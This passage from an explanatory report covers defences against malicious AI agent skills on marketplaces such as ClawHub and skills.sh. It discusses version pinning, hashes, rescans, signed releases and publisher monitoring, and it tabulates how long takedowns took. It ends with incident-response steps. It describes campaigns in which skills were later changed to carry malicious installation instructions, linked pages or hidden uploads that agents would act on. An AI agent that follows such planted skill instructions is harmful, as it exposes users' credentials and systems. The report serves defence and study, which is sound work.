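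Five skills are also too few to estimate how often ClawHub's scanners fail, particularly as Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it examined.

### Fixed versions and file hashes

The first control is pinning, which means installing one exact version, recording a hash of its files and blocking automatic updates. If even one character in the files changes, the hash changes, so a user or company can detect any difference from the approved version.

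Vercel's command-line tool for skills.sh does part of this. According to documentation on Mintlify, it keeps a "lock file" with each skill's source, folder hash and installation date. When the user checks for updates, the tool compares the stored hash with the latest one from the source. However, according to the documentation for skiletto, another installation tool, Vercel's lock file doesn't record the commit, which identifies an exact state of a repository. The tool can use the hash to detect that a skill has changed, but not to find the old version.

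Other tools do record the commit. The example in rosie's *docs/lockfile* lists the commit for each skill from GitHub and whether the skill is pinned or updates automatically. A company can keep the lockfile with its own code so that every employee gets the same versions.

A recorded hash also needs to be compared with the files on the user's computer, because an agent or another skill could alter them after installation. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes requiring an agent to ask a person before changing a loaded skill. The system would log the request with the hashes before and after the change, even if the person refused. A changed skill would need a new review before the next session.

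Pinning would have protected someone who installed the harmless Paperclip copy on 5 July, but not someone who first installed it on 12 July, when it was malicious. A hash of the skill's folder would have missed the code added elsewhere in the repository on 6 July, so it is worth recording the commit as well. In AIR's test, pinning would have made no difference because the skill's own files didn't have to change.

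Pinned skills also don't receive security fixes automatically, so someone has to look for updates and decide whether to accept them.

### A new scan at every change

A marketplace should scan each new version before offering it, and keep the previous version available in the meantime. A site that downloads skills from GitHub must first detect that a skill has changed, for example by comparing hashes every hour. Otherwise it may show an old audit next to new files.

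If installs in the Zenity campaign had arrived at a steady rate after 11 July, removing the malicious version within one day would have prevented about 95% of them. This assumes that a scan triggered by the change would have flagged the new instructions.

Users can run a similar check on their own computers. The installation tool ski shows the differences between the installed skill and the new version before it updates anything. It also scans every file before saving it, and if it reports a critical finding, it stops the installation until the user approves.

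A company probably can't have people review every update, but it can scan them all automatically and send a reviewer any that add a script, an outside address, an installation step or access to credentials. The reviewer should be able to see the whole skill, because a new line may change how the agent uses an old script.

### Links and dependencies

If the author moves linked instructions into the skill's folder, as the expert procedure recommends, the hash covers them too. If the skill needs a live page, a program can regularly compare that page with the copy the reviewer saved. A daily comparison would detect a lasting change after 12 hours on average, but agents could follow the new instructions until then.

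This check has limits because some pages change often for ordinary reasons, and a server can give the checking program a different page from the one it gives users. A company can reduce the remaining risk by allowing the agent to contact only approved addresses. The skill should specify exact versions and hashes for software packages, including any packages that those packages install.

Unit 42 recommends monitoring outgoing traffic and comparing each connection with the skill's documentation. This could reveal a hidden upload, but it wouldn't necessarily catch the financial adviser skill, because its SKILL.md named the outside address. Someone still has to decide whether to trust that address.

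### Signed releases

If a marketplace signs the version it scanned, as Koc and colleagues propose for ClawHub, an attacker who later changes the files can't produce a valid signature without the marketplace's secret key. A publisher's signature offers similar protection against someone who takes over a repository but doesn't have the publisher's key.

A signature doesn't make a malicious publisher trustworthy. The account behind the Zenity campaign could have signed its own skills. It published one of its Python packages through an authenticated workflow, but the package contained malicious code missing from the public source. Reviewers therefore have to inspect the files users will receive, even if the repository looks harmless.

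ClawHub's staff can link a plugin to a particular repository and build workflow, according to a copy of their guide on Tessl. This can help show where a release came from, but a new release still needs a scan.

### Monitoring publishers

Snyk's technical report noted that attackers republish the same malicious skill under new names or authors. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that ClawHub removed a fake version of its command-line tool on 3 February, but a variant called clawdhub1 was still active and had almost 100 installs.

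Besides checking the publisher's other skills, moderators who confirm a malicious skill should search the marketplace for files with the same hash. In the Zenity campaign, the repository had identical copies of the malicious installation guide in seven places, so a hash search for any one of them would have found the rest. Attackers can avoid exact matches by editing the files, so the search should also cover near-copies and shared web addresses.

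A new account that has a famous project's name and gets thousands of installs within days is also unusual enough to justify a review. The Paperclip imitator first became publicly active on GitHub three days before its skills appeared on skills.sh. A new account by itself is weak evidence of malice, since every honest author starts with one.

### Rescanning unchanged skills

A verdict can become outdated when scanners improve, even if the skill and everything it links to stay the same. *MalSkills* ran a new scanner on seven marketplaces and confirmed 400 skills as malicious. Of these, 262 came from ClawHub, skills.sh and Skills Directory, which all say they use security checks. Nobody had publicly disclosed these 262 before, though some may already have carried a warning, since a flag doesn't always remove a listing.

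Rescanning the 67,453 skills in ClawHub's May snapshot would cost about $78 in model use, at the price Yang and colleagues estimated for skill-vetter with Qwen3.6. But at the false-positive rate in their test, the scan would also flag more than 4,000 harmless skills.

Rescanning unchanged skills therefore makes sense when the scanner's rules, model or prompt improves. The skills to concentrate on are those that the old version passed and the new one flags. Running the same language-model scanner every night would add flags that reflect only random changes in its verdict. Lookups in a database of known malware don't have that problem and can run daily.

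### How quickly listings disappear

When ClawHub's moderators confirm a user's report, they can permanently withdraw one version of a skill instead of removing the whole skill. The staff guide describes a command that does this and makes the latest safe version the current one. If no usable version remains, the skill stays hidden. Withdrawing one version is useful when an attacker has taken over an honest author's skill. Banning a user hides everything that user owns.

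A few cases give a rough idea of how long removal takes:

| Case | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fake ClawHub tool | Discovery by Snyk to removal | 1 day |
| Paperclip copies on skills.sh | First listing to removal | 28 days |
| Paperclip copies on skills.sh | Malicious change to removal | 22 days |
| Paperclip copies on skills.sh | Zenity's report to removal | Within 12 hours |
| ClawHub skill disclosed by JFrog | Disclosure to mid-May, when it was still available | At least 6 weeks |
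| AIR's test skill on GitHub | AIR's report to Hoppe's article, when it was still available | 93 days |

In the Zenity campaign, nearly all the delay came before anyone reported the skills. Liu and colleagues likewise concluded that removing reported skills isn't enough, because until then users couldn't tell the 157 skills from harmless ones. In the JFrog and AIR cases, however, the skills stayed online after public disclosure. A marketplace should therefore follow security researchers' publications as well as the reports it receives.

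These cases became known because researchers wrote about them, so they may not be typical. Deletion records alone can't show whether they are. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), the earlier scan of 31,132 skills, excluded another 7,353 because their repositories no longer existed. Some of these may have been malicious, but authors also delete repositories for ordinary reasons. The researchers call for studies that follow skills over time.

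### Why installed copies remain

Removing a listing stops new installations from that page but doesn't delete copies already on users' computers. Li and colleagues found no mechanism in the skill format for withdrawing installed copies. OpenClaw tells users not to install a hidden or blocked release, but its moderation rules don't describe a way to remove one that is already installed. TechRadar reported that users had to delete the skills themselves after the Zenity campaign.

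Other websites may also keep copies. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) found that a public download service for Go programming language packages often continued to supply malicious versions after their GitHub repositories had disappeared. A marketplace that stores its own copies of skills has to delete them separately, even if the original repository is gone.

Deleting the skill may not undo the damage either. It may have changed the agent's memory or settings, and Unit 42 describes earlier ClawHub skills that created scheduled tasks which survived their removal. When a company learns that an installed skill is malicious, it should work through these steps:

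1. Search every computer for the skill's name, file hashes and known copies. An up-to-date list of installed skills makes this much faster.
2. Disconnect affected agents and save their logs before deleting anything.
3. Find out whether the malicious version ran. Network logs may show connections to the attacker's addresses, but missing entries don't prove that nothing happened.
4. If it ran, treat the agent and the computer as compromised. Replace every password, key and token they could reach, using a different computer. Do the same if nobody can rule out that it ran.
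5. Remove the skill, then check the agent's memory, settings and scheduled tasks. If the malicious code ran with broad access, reinstalling the computer is safer than trying to find every change.
6. Block the known versions and addresses so that another employee, or an automatic update, can't bring the skill back.
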